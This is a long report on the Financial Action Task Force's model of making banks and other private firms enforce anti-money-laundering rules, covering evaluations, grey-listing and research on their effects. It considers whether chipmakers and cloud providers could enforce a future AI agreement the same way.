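# Deputizing private firms to enforce international rules: the Financial Action Task Force model and its use for AI

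## Deputized enforcement and how banks came to do it

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets the international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Money laundering means passing the proceeds of crime through accounts, companies or purchases until they look legitimate. FATF has no police and cannot fine a bank. Instead, governments that follow its standards require banks, casinos, lawyers and others in the private sector to identify their customers, monitor what they do, and report anything suspicious to the state. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) governance have cited FATF as a possible model, because private firms also control access to the computing power that developers of advanced AI need.

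An American case from 2007 shows how the duty works. Staff at North Fork Bank in New York noticed that a customer was sending money to an obscure company in instalments and, according to press accounts, that he wanted his name off the transfers. The bank filed a suspicious-activity report (SAR), a confidential report to the state about a suspected crime. The customer was Eliot Spitzer, the governor of New York. Tax investigators who took up the report first suspected bribery, but found that he was paying a prostitution ring. Spitzer resigned in March 2008, and prosecutors later decided not to charge him. No police officer had asked North Fork about Spitzer, and the bank had lost nothing by his payments. It reported him because US law required it to, and the law also forbade it to tell him.

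### What deputization means, and when it makes sense

Deputization means making private firms legally responsible for detecting, blocking or reporting other people's violations. A deputized firm must do this, usually at its own expense, and faces punishment if it ignores a customer's violations. Ordinary regulation, such as a limit on a power station's emissions, holds a firm responsible for its own conduct. A shopkeeper who chooses to call the police is not deputized either, nor is a security company that a government hires and pays.

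Banks are the largest example, but airlines must also check passengers' identities and turn some of them away, and some governments require telephone and internet companies to keep data on their customers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, cite these cases to argue that cloud companies could do similar work for AI. Regulators also require some firms to police their business partners. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes firms that must include a right to inspect their partners in their contracts, and must pressure or punish any partner they catch breaking the rules. He thinks this can help regulators who are short of money, but warns that bad design could create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority".

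In *Gatekeepers*, the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should impose liability on people who neither commit a wrong nor chiefly profit from it but could prevent it. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and employers who hire illegal immigrants. He argued that such liability makes sense when four conditions hold. The penalties a state can realistically impose on wrongdoers fail to deter them, and the market gives the third party too little reason to step in on its own. The third party can reliably stop the misconduct, even if the wrongdoer looks for someone more willing to help, and the law can get the third party to detect the misconduct at an acceptable cost.

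Banks easily meet the conditions about penalties and incentives. Launderers are hard to punish directly because they hide the link between the crime and the criminal, and they may live where no prosecutor can reach them. Banks have little incentive of their own to stop them, since they earn fees on dirty deposits as well as clean ones. With card fraud, by contrast, banks often bear the losses, and they built elaborate detection systems to protect themselves. The other conditions are harder to meet. A customer turned away by one bank can try another, including one abroad, so a duty on only some banks mostly moves the money elsewhere. Detection is harder still, because a bank sees payments and has to guess at the crime behind them.

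Kraakman also distinguished gatekeepers, who block misconduct by withholding their cooperation, from whistleblowers, who disclose it to somebody else. Banks have to do both jobs, which can conflict. A bank that closes a suspect's account has done its duty as a gatekeeper, but it may have cut off investigators' best source of information about him.

### From cash reports to forty Recommendations

The United States was the first country to deputize its banks on a significant scale. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 gave the Treasury power to make banks keep records and report large cash transactions, and the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000. Bankers and civil-liberties groups sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the reporting rules in 1974. Compliance was poor for years. In 1985 the First National Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash transactions with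 foreign banks. The following year, Congress made it a federal crime to launder money or to split up deposits to stay under the reporting threshold.

In the 1990s, banks' reporting duties began to require judgment. To report a cash transaction, a teller only has to count the money and fill in a form. A 1992 law let the Treasury also require reports of suspicious transactions, which American banks filed on a single form from 1996. Banks now had to form an opinion about their customers, and a supervisor could later say that the opinion was wrong. The duty to report suspicious transactions causes much of the expense and most of the arguments about unfair treatment discussed in later sections.

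American rules could do little about banks abroad. In July 1989 the leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, met in Paris and set up FATF. Its members were the G7 countries, eight other European and Pacific countries, and the European Commission. According to the introduction to its current Recommendations (FATF 2012), FATF drew up the original Forty Recommendations in 1990 to combat the laundering of drug money and extended them well beyond drugs in 1996. In October 2001, weeks after the attacks of 11 September, it took on terrorist financing and issued eight Special Recommendations, later adding a ninth. A general revision followed in 2003 (FATF 2012).

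The banks' existing skills were poorly suited to detecting terrorist financing. Launderers bring in large sums from past crimes, whereas terrorists may spend small, legal sums on a future crime. The staff of the US 9/11 Commission later found that no financial institution had filed a suspicious activity report on any of the nineteen hijackers before the attacks. An AI agreement would face a similar problem, because the harm it aimed to prevent would also lie in the future and the purchase preceding it would look like any other.

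In 2008 member states widened FATF's mandate again to cover the financing of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The resulting duty is narrow. Under Recommendation 7, countries should freeze the assets of people and organisations that the UN Security Council has named, and FATF defines the risk as "strictly and only" the breach or evasion of those sanctions. Banks therefore check names against that list and aren't expected to recognise a weapons program from its invoices, though a good bank may sometimes do so.

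The text in force today dates from February 2012, when FATF merged the special recommendations on terrorism into the general ones, which again numbered forty. The old rule on customer checks became Recommendation 10, and the two rules on reporting suspicions became Recommendation 20. None of the forty binds a firm until a state writes it into national law.

The most recent large extension came in 2019, ten years after Bitcoin appeared, when FATF spelled out how its standards apply to "virtual asset service providers", the exchanges where people buy and sell crypto-assets and the companies that hold or transfer them for others. These firms had to identify customers and report suspicions much as banks did. As in earlier extensions, criminals had moved to a channel that nobody watched, and governments then deputized the firms that ran it. A scheme for AI that began with a few large cloud providers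 would probably have to grow in the same way.

### Who must check, and who belongs

European law uses the term "obliged entities" for the firms and professions that must check customers and file reports. FATF's own list covers financial institutions (banks, money-transfer services, currency exchanges, securities brokers and life insurers) and what it calls designated non-financial businesses and professions. The second group includes estate agents, companies that set up trusts and shell companies for others, casinos when a customer's transactions reach 3,000 dollars or euros, and dealers in precious metals and stones when they take 15,000 or more in cash. Lawyers, notaries and accountants are covered only for certain work, such as buying property, managing a client's money or forming a company. States can extend the rules to others, and the European Union will add professional football clubs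 and players' agents in 2029.

All obliged entities must identify a customer's beneficial owner, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls the customer, or on whose behalf someone carries out a transaction. If a company belongs to a second company and that one to a trust, the obliged entity must follow the chain of ownership until it reaches a person. The idea carries over easily to computing, since a shell company that rents AI chips also has a beneficial owner.

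FATF has a fairly small membership. After Indonesia joined in 2023, it had forty members, of which 38 were countries or territories and two were regional organizations, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. The United States was a founder. Russia joined in 2003, China in 2007 and India in 2010, and FATF suspended Russia in February 2023. Most other states take part through nine regional bodies modeled on FATF, and by 2012 FATF could claim that over 180 countries had endorsed its standards. Some places that are very important to AI take part only through these bodies. Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, belongs to the Asia/Pacific one as Chinese Taipei.

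The model attracts people who think about AI partly because the United States and China both belong to the Financial Action Task Force and are subject to the same standards and reviews.

### The firms that states might deputize for AI

Compute, the processing power of AI chips, passes through several companies before anybody trains a model with it. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips. Foundries, above all TSMC, manufacture them, and specialist companies package and test them. Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into machines. Cloud companies, among them Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Oracle, Alibaba and Tencent, rent the machines out, while some data-center operators supply only the building, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines. Several of the big cloud companies also develop advanced AI themselves or have close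 ties to a company that does. If they were deputized, they would be checking their own research departments or close partners, so Heim and colleagues insist that oversight cover a company's internal use of compute as well as what it sells.

Judged by Kraakman's conditions, these firms have as plain an incentive problem as banks, because a chipmaker earns money on every chip, whatever the buyer does with it. Their power to stop a violation looks better, because a developer whom one supplier refuses has few others to go to. Their ability to detect one depends on the rule. Heim and colleagues think that cloud companies could probably work out, largely from data they already collect for billing and operations, whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much compute the job has used. The companies cannot verify what data went into the training, or whether the customer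 ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Enforcing a limit on quantities would thus resemble filing the old $10,000 cash report, while enforcing a ban on some dangerous kind of model would be closer to reporting a suspicion.

Comparisons between AI governance and FATF date back to at least 2023. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) compared FATF with the bodies for civil aviation and atomic energy, and concluded that asking which functions AI governance needs was more useful than asking which institution it should copy. One function it took from FATF, among others, was setting common standards and getting states to apply them consistently. Microsoft is one of the largest cloud providers and would itself be a candidate for deputization, so its conclusions may reflect its own interests.

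### No agreement to enforce yet

As of early December 2026, no binding international agreement limits the development of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit training runs. The European Union's AI Act binds its member states and places extra duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models, but it is the law of one bloc and allows developers to build them.

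During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely except that the White House version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese version uses "AI". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

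The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent announced a more definite result on his return, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks contains that promise, and Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Even if both sides keep the promise, it covers only how armed forces make decisions, so chipmakers and cloud providers would have nothing to check.

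Other governments want more. At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin discussions, not yet negotiations, on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that French President Emmanuel Macron said at the same summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that access to markets should depend on accepting its principles. This is the closest of the current proposals to FATF's method, which makes it expensive for outsiders to ignore the standard. Britain hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit of November 2027. The safeguards in IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* include human control of AI systems, incident reports from developers and independent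 assessment of how companies manage their risks. These safeguards place duties on the companies that build AI but don't mention those that supply the compute.

OpenAI has proposed that the industry share limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities and adjust them over time, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. On 4 December, executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch of a set of principles under the patronage of King Charles III. The principles ask developers and deployers to share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but the drafters did not intend them to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

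Deputization can spread without a treaty creating the standard-setter, as it did with FATF, but FATF could draw on existing treaties to define the offence. The UN's Vienna Convention of 1988 had already obliged its parties to make laundering drug money a crime, and FATF still tells countries to base their definition of the offence on that convention and the later Palermo Convention against organised crime. Banks in a hundred countries could look for the same thing because governments had agreed on what it was. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent offence for AI. Chipmakers and cloud providers already have to look for violations of national law, chiefly US export controls. When the US tightened those controls on 16 November to restrict remote access to advanced chips, China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected.

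## How FATF standards become law for private firms

The forty Recommendations are soft law, meaning standards that states promise politically to follow without binding themselves legally. They are not a treaty, so no government signed or ratified them. They reach a bank only after a legislature or ministry has turned them into law, a supervisor has added detailed rules and the bank has written its own procedure. Each of these bodies can tighten, weaken or delay the standard.

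### Recommendation 10 on its way to a bank

Recommendation 10 covers customer due diligence (CDD), which means finding out who a customer is and watching what the customer does. Under it, countries should require financial institutions to verify the customer's identity, identify the beneficial owner, understand the purpose of the relationship, and monitor it for as long as it lasts. The duty arises when a relationship begins, when a one-off transaction exceeds 15,000 dollars or euros, and when the institution suspects a crime or doubts what the customer told it earlier. An institution that cannot finish the checks should refuse the business and consider reporting the customer.

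FATF specifies how strong the legal basis must be but leaves much of the content to each country. A country must put the basic duty in law but may put the details in "enforceable means", FATF's term for regulators' rules and instructions that carry penalties. FATF also sets no fixed threshold for how large a stake makes someone a beneficial owner. Its note on Recommendation 10 mentions 25 percent only as an example of a threshold a country might choose.

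For three decades the European Union put these standards into directives, which each member state had to write into its own law. Directives are binding and the EU's court can enforce them, but the national versions diverged. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) cites "a fragmented approach along national lines" as a problem. A regulation applies to firms directly, without a national statute. Most of this one takes effect on 10 July 2027, according to the *EU AMLR Compliance Guide* from Shufti Pro, a company that sells identity checks.

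EU lawmakers wanted rules at least as strict as the international ones, and in places they went further. The threshold for one-off transactions is €10,000 instead of €15,000, and only €1,000 for money transfers and crypto-assets. FATF's four measures have become nine, though some of the additions, such as checking customers against sanctions lists, come from other Recommendations. FATF gave 25 percent ownership as an example of a threshold, but the EU made it a rule and specified that indirect stakes are calculated by multiplication. If a woman owns 60 percent of a holding company that owns half of the customer, she owns 30 percent of the customer (0.6 × 0.5), so the bank must identify her. If she owned 40 percent of the holding company, her stake would be 20 percent and the bank would not have to identify her, unless she controlled the customer in some other way.

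AMLA, the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, then drafts technical standards that become binding once the European Commission adopts them. Its draft *RTS on customer due diligence* (2026), published for consultation in February, sets out what information firms need for their checks. According to the preamble, AMLA wants common parameters across the EU, which each firm then adjusts to the risk its customers pose.

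The bank itself writes the last layer of rules. Under the EU regulation, it must assess the risks of its whole business, adopt internal policies, train its staff and appoint a compliance officer whom it may not punish for unwelcome decisions. It can hire contractors to do much of the checking, but it must itself approve the policies and decide whether to accept a customer, and it remains liable for the contractors' mistakes. The employee who opens an account will probably never read Recommendation 10, but will follow a checklist that specifies which documents to collect and who must approve an exception.

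The United States took longer to require checks on beneficial owners. FATF included them in its standard on customer checks in 2003, but the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) issued its customer due diligence rule only in 2016, using the Treasury's broad powers under the Bank Secrecy Act. Firms had until May 2018 to comply. The rule required banks to identify everyone who owned 25 percent or more of a company opening an account, plus one person who ran it.

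Until February 2026, banks had to check a company's owners each time it opened an account. FinCEN then dropped that requirement. Banks must now check when the company opens its first account, when they learn something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures call for it. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes in *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements* that a bank may still check at every new account. Part of a bank's legal duty therefore depends on procedures it writes itself, and examiners judge whether those procedures are adequate.

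The EU and US rules are both based on Recommendation 10, but they differ in three ways. The American rule covers only banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and futures firms (Mondaq, *FinCEN Grants Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Verification Requirements*), while the EU's covers every kind of obliged entity. An American bank can generally accept a company's statement of who owns it unless the bank has reason to doubt it, but a European bank must also consult an official register of owners and normally report any discrepancy within 14 days. The US created a register too, but FinCEN exempted American companies from it in March 2025. FinCEN could also relax its rule by issuing an order, whereas the EU's core duties can change only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree.

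Legislators can also deputize too many firms. The EU went well beyond FATF's standards by imposing these duties on anyone who took more than €10,000 in cash for goods. The 2024 regulation releases most of those traders because they understood the duty poorly, supervisors seldom checked them, and they filed few reports. The EU replaced the duty with a general cap on cash payments. Small resellers of AI chips might have the same problems, and a flat limit on what they may sell could achieve more than a duty to judge their customers.

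### The travel rule as a test of speed

The "travel rule" requires a bank to include the names of the payer and the payee when it sends a wire transfer. Its extension to crypto-assets shows how long a new standard takes to reach firms. FATF amended Recommendation 15 in October 2018 to cover crypto businesses, and in June 2019 it adopted a detailed interpretive note that included the travel rule. An exchange that sends a customer's bitcoin to another exchange must now obtain, keep and pass on information about both parties. Crypto exchanges had to build a common messaging system for this, which banks already had.

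National legislatures took years, compared with FATF's eight months. In FATF's survey for 2023, 35 jurisdictions reported having passed a travel-rule law. The number rose to 65 in 2024, 85 in 2025 and 91 in the latest count, published in July in the *Targeted Update* on virtual assets (FATF, 2026).

FATF reports the latest figure as 83 percent, up from 73 percent a year earlier. Both percentages are shares of the jurisdictions that answered the question, and that number fell from 117 to 109. FATF's network has 205 jurisdictions, and 58 of them did not return the survey. The 91 laws amount to 44 percent of the network, although the 21 jurisdictions that ban crypto businesses outright have little need for such a law.

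Governments have reported travel rule laws in 91 jurisdictions. Outside evaluators had assessed 149 jurisdictions by April 2026 and found that 43 met or mostly met the criterion that includes the travel rule. The two counts can differ because the criterion also covers other duties and some assessments may predate recent laws. Of the 91 jurisdictions with a law, 55 had not yet taken any supervisory or enforcement action over it.

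A treaty would not necessarily have been slower. The Palermo Convention, adopted by the UN General Assembly in November 2000, had the forty ratifications it needed in under three years, whereas the crypto travel rule had led to 35 laws after about four. The comparison favors the treaty, since ratifying a text is easier than writing and passing a detailed statute, but it suggests that soft law saves time mainly at the international stage.

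Because of this delay, an exchange that must send customer data may find that the exchange at the other end has no duty to receive it. Some exchanges also base themselves where supervision is weak and, according to FATF, charge less because their compliance costs are lower. Cloud companies outside an AI agreement could compete in the same way. Nvidia also released three generations of data-center chips (the A100, the H100 and Blackwell) between June 2019 and July 2026, so a threshold based on a chip's performance would have needed revising several times before half the world had adopted it.

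### How the rules reach 205 jurisdictions

Caribbean countries set up the first of the nine regional bodies in the early 1990s, and by 2004 there were others for Asia and the Pacific, Latin America, the Middle East and North Africa, Eurasia, three parts of Africa, and the European countries outside FATF. A state that joins one promises to adopt FATF's standards, and the members evaluate one another by FATF's method. The regional bodies can send delegations to FATF's meetings and comment on drafts, but FATF's members make the decisions by consensus.

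Of the 205 jurisdictions, 167 belong only to a regional body. They have committed to rules they had no vote on, and many have been slow to apply them. FATF members account for 34 of the 91 travel-rule laws, members of Moneyval, the regional body for the rest of Europe, account for 26, and the more than one hundred members of the other eight regional bodies account for 31. FATF attributes the gap partly to limited capacity. A small finance ministry may have nobody who can draft a crypto law or inspect an exchange.

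The EU regulation also requires a parent bank to apply EU standards to its branches and subsidiaries in countries with weaker rules. If local law makes this impossible, EU supervisors can order the group to end customer relationships there or close its operations. This approach would suit cloud computing well, because a few large groups run data centers in many countries, and a rule on the parent company would cover data centers even in countries that had passed no law.

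### Who gave FATF the right?

Critics object that a group of mostly large economies writes rules for everyone else. Finance ministry officials negotiate the text in closed meetings. Parliaments elsewhere receive it nearly finished and know their banks may suffer if they reject it, because FATF publicly lists states that fall short. The costs also fall unevenly, since a poor country with little money laundering must still pay for a supervisor, a reporting agency and trained bank staff, partly to protect richer countries from crime.

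FATF responds that joining a regional body is voluntary and that it consults those bodies and the private sector when drafting its standards. It also notes that the introduction to its Recommendations lets countries adapt the measures to their own circumstances. It can also point to the UN Security Council, which in 2005 strongly urged all UN members to implement the standards. In 2024, FATF began inviting a few members of regional bodies to its meetings as guests, starting with the Cayman Islands and Senegal.

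Most of these defenses are weaker than they sound. Being consulted is not the same as having a vote, and consent means less when staying out is expensive. The Security Council is even smaller than FATF, and its five permanent members had all joined FATF by 2007. Countries do have freedom to adapt the standards, as the American and European versions of Recommendation 10 show, but large economies can use it with more confidence than small ones. A better defense is that the objection applies more to how the standards are made than to what they require. Few governments argue in public that banks should accept anonymous accounts. An AI standard would have no such agreement behind it, so governments that had not helped to write it would have more reason to resist.

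### What soft law gains and loses

Because the Recommendations are not a treaty, FATF can amend them at an ordinary meeting. Changes take effect without ratification by member states, and a US president can accept them without a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Governments that could hardly sign a treaty together can also take part. China and Taiwan both belong to the Asia/Pacific regional body, but Beijing would almost certainly refuse to join a treaty that Taiwan had signed as a state. If a scheme to control AI chips copied FATF's membership, however, Taiwan would have to enforce rules it could not vote on, even though its factories make most of the advanced chips.

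The drawback of letting each state write its own version of the FATF standards is that the rules differ between countries. A bank that operates in forty countries has to follow forty versions of Recommendation 10, and a criminal can look for the weakest. The EU's binding directives drew the same complaint, so soft law is not the only cause. The EU has removed the differences only by taking away its members' power to write their own versions, which no worldwide body could easily do. An AI agreement might avoid some of these differences by putting exact numbers in the common text, such as the amount of computing power that triggers a check, and leaving only penalties and procedure to national law.

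FATF has no court. Parties to the Palermo Convention can in principle take a dispute over its meaning to the International Court of Justice, but a country that thinks FATF has misjudged its laws can argue only before FATF and the other governments in its network. A customer turned away by a bank can challenge the bank's decision or the national law, but not the Recommendations themselves, and her chances depend on where she lives. In the EU such challenges sometimes succeed. In November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down a provision that had opened company-ownership registers to the public, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. The ruling bound the EU's member states but did not change FATF's standard.

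## How states are evaluated and listed

FATF relies on publicity because it cannot sue or fine a state that ignores its standards. It publishes a detailed report on each state's performance and, after each of its three yearly meetings, two lists of states that have done badly. Banks, investors and other governments mostly decide for themselves how to react, though in some places the law requires a particular response.

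### A mutual evaluation from start to finish

FATF calls its reviews mutual evaluations because officials from other states carry them out. A review takes about a year and a half, and FATF (2024) sets the schedule almost week by week. At least seven months before the evaluators visit, the government submits a self-assessment, which includes an account of its risks and a questionnaire on the laws it has changed since its last review. Other countries can report how well the government has answered their requests for help with investigations. The evaluators then decide which areas need more or less attention, if possible in agreement with the government.

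The evaluators do much of the legal checking at their desks, going through the relevant laws criterion by criterion, then send the government a draft and consider its comments. About four months before the visit, the government sends statistics and case studies to show that its system works in practice. The evaluators count only measures that will be in force by the end of the visit, so governments have good reason to hurry bills through parliament.

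The visit lasts about three weeks. In Canada in November 2025, experts from six FATF members and one regional body held more than 80 sessions with roughly 700 people, according to *Canada's AML Report Card* (2026) by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. Evaluators also interview banks and other private firms, and can ask officials to stay out of the room if their presence might make people less frank.

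At least 29 weeks then pass before the plenary, the meeting of all members that adopts the report. The government comments on two drafts and meets the evaluators in person to settle disagreements. Reviewers from countries that did not supply evaluators check the report's reasoning and its consistency with earlier reports, but they cannot change it. The plenary discusses the report for three or four hours, concentrating on a few disputed points, usually five. It can order changes only by consensus, which makes it hard for a government with only a few allies to raise its ratings.

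Peer review still gives members a reason to be lenient, since they will later be evaluated themselves. Published reasoning and outside reviewers limit this, but no independent body checks the final result.

### Grades for laws and grades for results

Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026) explains that evaluators give each state two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, they check whether the state has the laws, institutions and powers that each of the forty Recommendations requires, and rate it compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each one. For effectiveness, they judge how well the system works against eleven "Immediate Outcomes", such as whether the state prosecutes launderers and whether criminals can hide behind companies, and rate each outcome high, substantial, moderate or low.

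The two sets can conflict, as FATF's reports on Canada and the United States showed this autumn. The American figures come from ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (1 December 2026).

| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rated compliant or largely compliant | 36 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Outcomes rated high or substantial | 6 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
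| Type of follow-up | Regular | Enhanced |

Canada has more complete laws than the United States, which gets better results but still went into enhanced follow-up, the closer form of monitoring. Neither country went on the grey list, although some in the industry had thought Canada might after enforcement actions against several of its large banks.

### What changed in the current round

FATF began its fifth round of evaluations in 2024 under rules it adopted in 2022. FATF (2022) shortened the cycle to six years. Canada and the United States had each gone ten years between reports. FATF now gives priority to states with old reports, high risks or large financial sectors. Evaluators focus their legal review on Recommendations where the state's law or FATF's standard has changed, leaving more time for judging results.

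Each state also receives a roadmap of "Key Recommended Actions" and has three years to complete it. Evaluators normally set no more than two or three such actions for each weak outcome, and Canada received twelve in total. A state that fails to act will automatically face measures that can include a public statement of concern. The first deadlines fall in 2028, so it is too early to know how strictly FATF will apply them to its own members.

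### Onto the lists and off them

The grey list, officially "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", is for states that have serious weaknesses but have promised to correct them. The black list, officially "high-risk jurisdictions subject to a call for action", is for the worst cases.

Most states reach the grey list through poor ratings. Under the rules of the previous round, any of the following could trigger a review for listing:

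- ratings of partially compliant or non-compliant on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations;
- such ratings on at least three of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism sanctions, customer checks, record-keeping and reporting;
- low ratings on at least six of the eleven outcomes;
- low or moderate ratings on at least nine outcomes, with at least two of them low.

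A state can also come under review because it refuses to take part in evaluations or publish the results, or because a FATF member or regional body nominates it. The state then normally has a year to improve before the plenary decides whether to list it. In October 2024 FATF changed its priorities to concentrate on its own members, high-income countries and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It reviews the poorest countries only if they pose a significant risk, and gives them two years instead of one.

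A government that goes on the grey list agrees to an action plan with deadlines. Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog returns Iraq to financial crime list* reports that Iraq, which FATF added in June, must improve its detection of informal money-transfer services, write a law for crypto businesses, punish breaches of the rules effectively, and bring more money-laundering and terrorist-financing cases. The plan also calls for more suspicious-transaction reports from high-risk sectors. A government can therefore be pressed over how much its private firms report, as well as over its own conduct.

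To leave the grey list, a state must finish its action plan and then pass an on-site visit. A state that fails to finish can move to the black list, as Myanmar did in October 2022. Vietnam is now late with its plan, and FATF has said it will consider next steps if it sees no tangible improvement by February 2027.

FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June. The October plenary removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The grey list now has 18 jurisdictions and the black list has three.

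| List | What FATF asks of other states | Jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Black, with countermeasures | Restrict financial dealings, in addition to extra checks | Iran, North Korea |
| Black, without countermeasures | Extra checks in proportion to the risk | Myanmar |
| Grey | Take the listing into account when judging risk | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen |

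Côte d'Ivoire spent two years on FATF's grey list. FATF listed it on 25 October 2024 because of weaknesses in how it detected and prevented illicit transactions. Its government agreed to a plan covering financial supervision, investigations, information-sharing and enforcement. Over the next twenty months it supervised banks more closely, made it easier to find out who owned companies, cooperated more with foreign investigators and brought more prosecutions. On 19 June 2026 FATF found the plan substantially complete and approved a visit to check that the reforms were working and would last. It removed the country from the list on 30 October. allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026) cautioned that removal would not guarantee cheaper borrowing or more investment, since banks would still judge risk for themselves.

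### Do the lists work through markets?

FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to everyone from a grey-listed country. If the grey list changes what governments do, it must be partly because banks and investors react more strongly than FATF asks.

The political scientist Julia Morse tested this idea in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She examined whether states had made terrorist financing a crime, as FATF requires, between 2010, when FATF began publishing the lists in their present form, and 2015. Listed states were more likely than unlisted ones to change their laws. Her book *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) explains how listing leads to reform. Foreign banks cut their lending to a listed country, its own banks then lobby the government for reform, and the government passes the laws to get off the list. She calls this "unofficial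 market enforcement".

The results fit her explanation, but they also fit others. FATF gives a listed government an exact list of the laws it wants, and often technical help in drafting them, so a government might pass them faster even if no bank had noticed the listing. States with the weakest laws were also the most likely to be listed, and they had the most laws left to pass. A study of when laws change also cannot show whether anyone enforces them.

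Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, estimated the economic effect of grey-listing using data on 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. They used a machine-learning method to choose which of many country characteristics to control for. On average, grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP. In separate estimates, foreign direct investment fell by 3.0 percent of GDP, portfolio investment by 2.9 percent and other flows, mainly bank lending, by 3.6 percent.

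Those numbers are very large. Many developing countries receive little more than 7.6 percent of GDP in foreign capital in an ordinary year, so the average drop would remove most of it. Small financial centres, whose inflows are huge relative to their economies, may have pulled the average up. FATF also doesn't list countries at random. A state with a corrupt government or a failing banking system may lose investors and do badly in its evaluation for the same reason, and statistical controls can correct only for what researchers can measure.

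Other research has found smaller effects or none. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) used records from SWIFT, the network that carries messages between banks, and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad. The number they sent did not change, and there was little sign of an effect on trade. Robert Kudrle's *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (2009), which covered an earlier generation of blacklists, found no consistent effect on bank deposits and loans in the places listed. The United Arab Emirates was on the grey list from March 2022 to February 2024, and UN figures show foreign direct investment there rising from about $21 billion in 2021 to about $31 billion in 2023. Oil wealth and an influx of Russian money may explain much of the increase, but a rich financial centre can evidently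 do well while on the list.

These studies suggest that listing usually does some harm, and that the IMF paper's figure overstates it for a typical country. Some of the harm comes from law rather than markets. The European Union keeps its own list, which largely copies FATF's, and requires its banks to make extra checks on dealings with the countries on it. American law is looser and leaves banks to judge the risk. Listing under an AI agreement could create similar pressure only if chip sellers and cloud companies responded to the list in the same way, or if laws required them to.

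### Laws passed for show

A government that wants to get off the list may pass the laws FATF asks for and then leave them unused. Jason Sharman argued in *The Money Laundry* (2011) that many developing countries adopted these rules mainly to avoid blacklisting and protect their reputations, not because they expected them to reduce crime. The ratings give his argument some support. Evaluators rated 84 percent of outcomes low in the least developed countries, FATF's president Giles Thomson said in The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Some of those low ratings must reflect poverty more than insincerity, because a country with few trained investigators will get poor results even if its government is sincere.

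FATF has tried to close this gap. It has rated outcomes as well as laws since its previous round, and it now asks for investigations and prosecutions in its action plans. The on-site visit before a state's removal is also meant to catch reforms that exist only on paper. These measures don't guarantee that reforms will last, however. Iraq returned to the list this year, eight years after leaving it.

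The United States is the clearest recent case of reversal. In 2024 FATF raised its rating on Recommendation 24, which concerns who owns companies, from non-compliant to largely compliant (FATF, *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). The upgrade rested partly on the Corporate Transparency Act, the law behind the American ownership register, according to the legal site JD Supra. Within about a year, in March 2025, the Treasury exempted American companies from the law. In August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already supplied, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Final Rule Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for US Companies* (2026).

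### Do powerful states escape?

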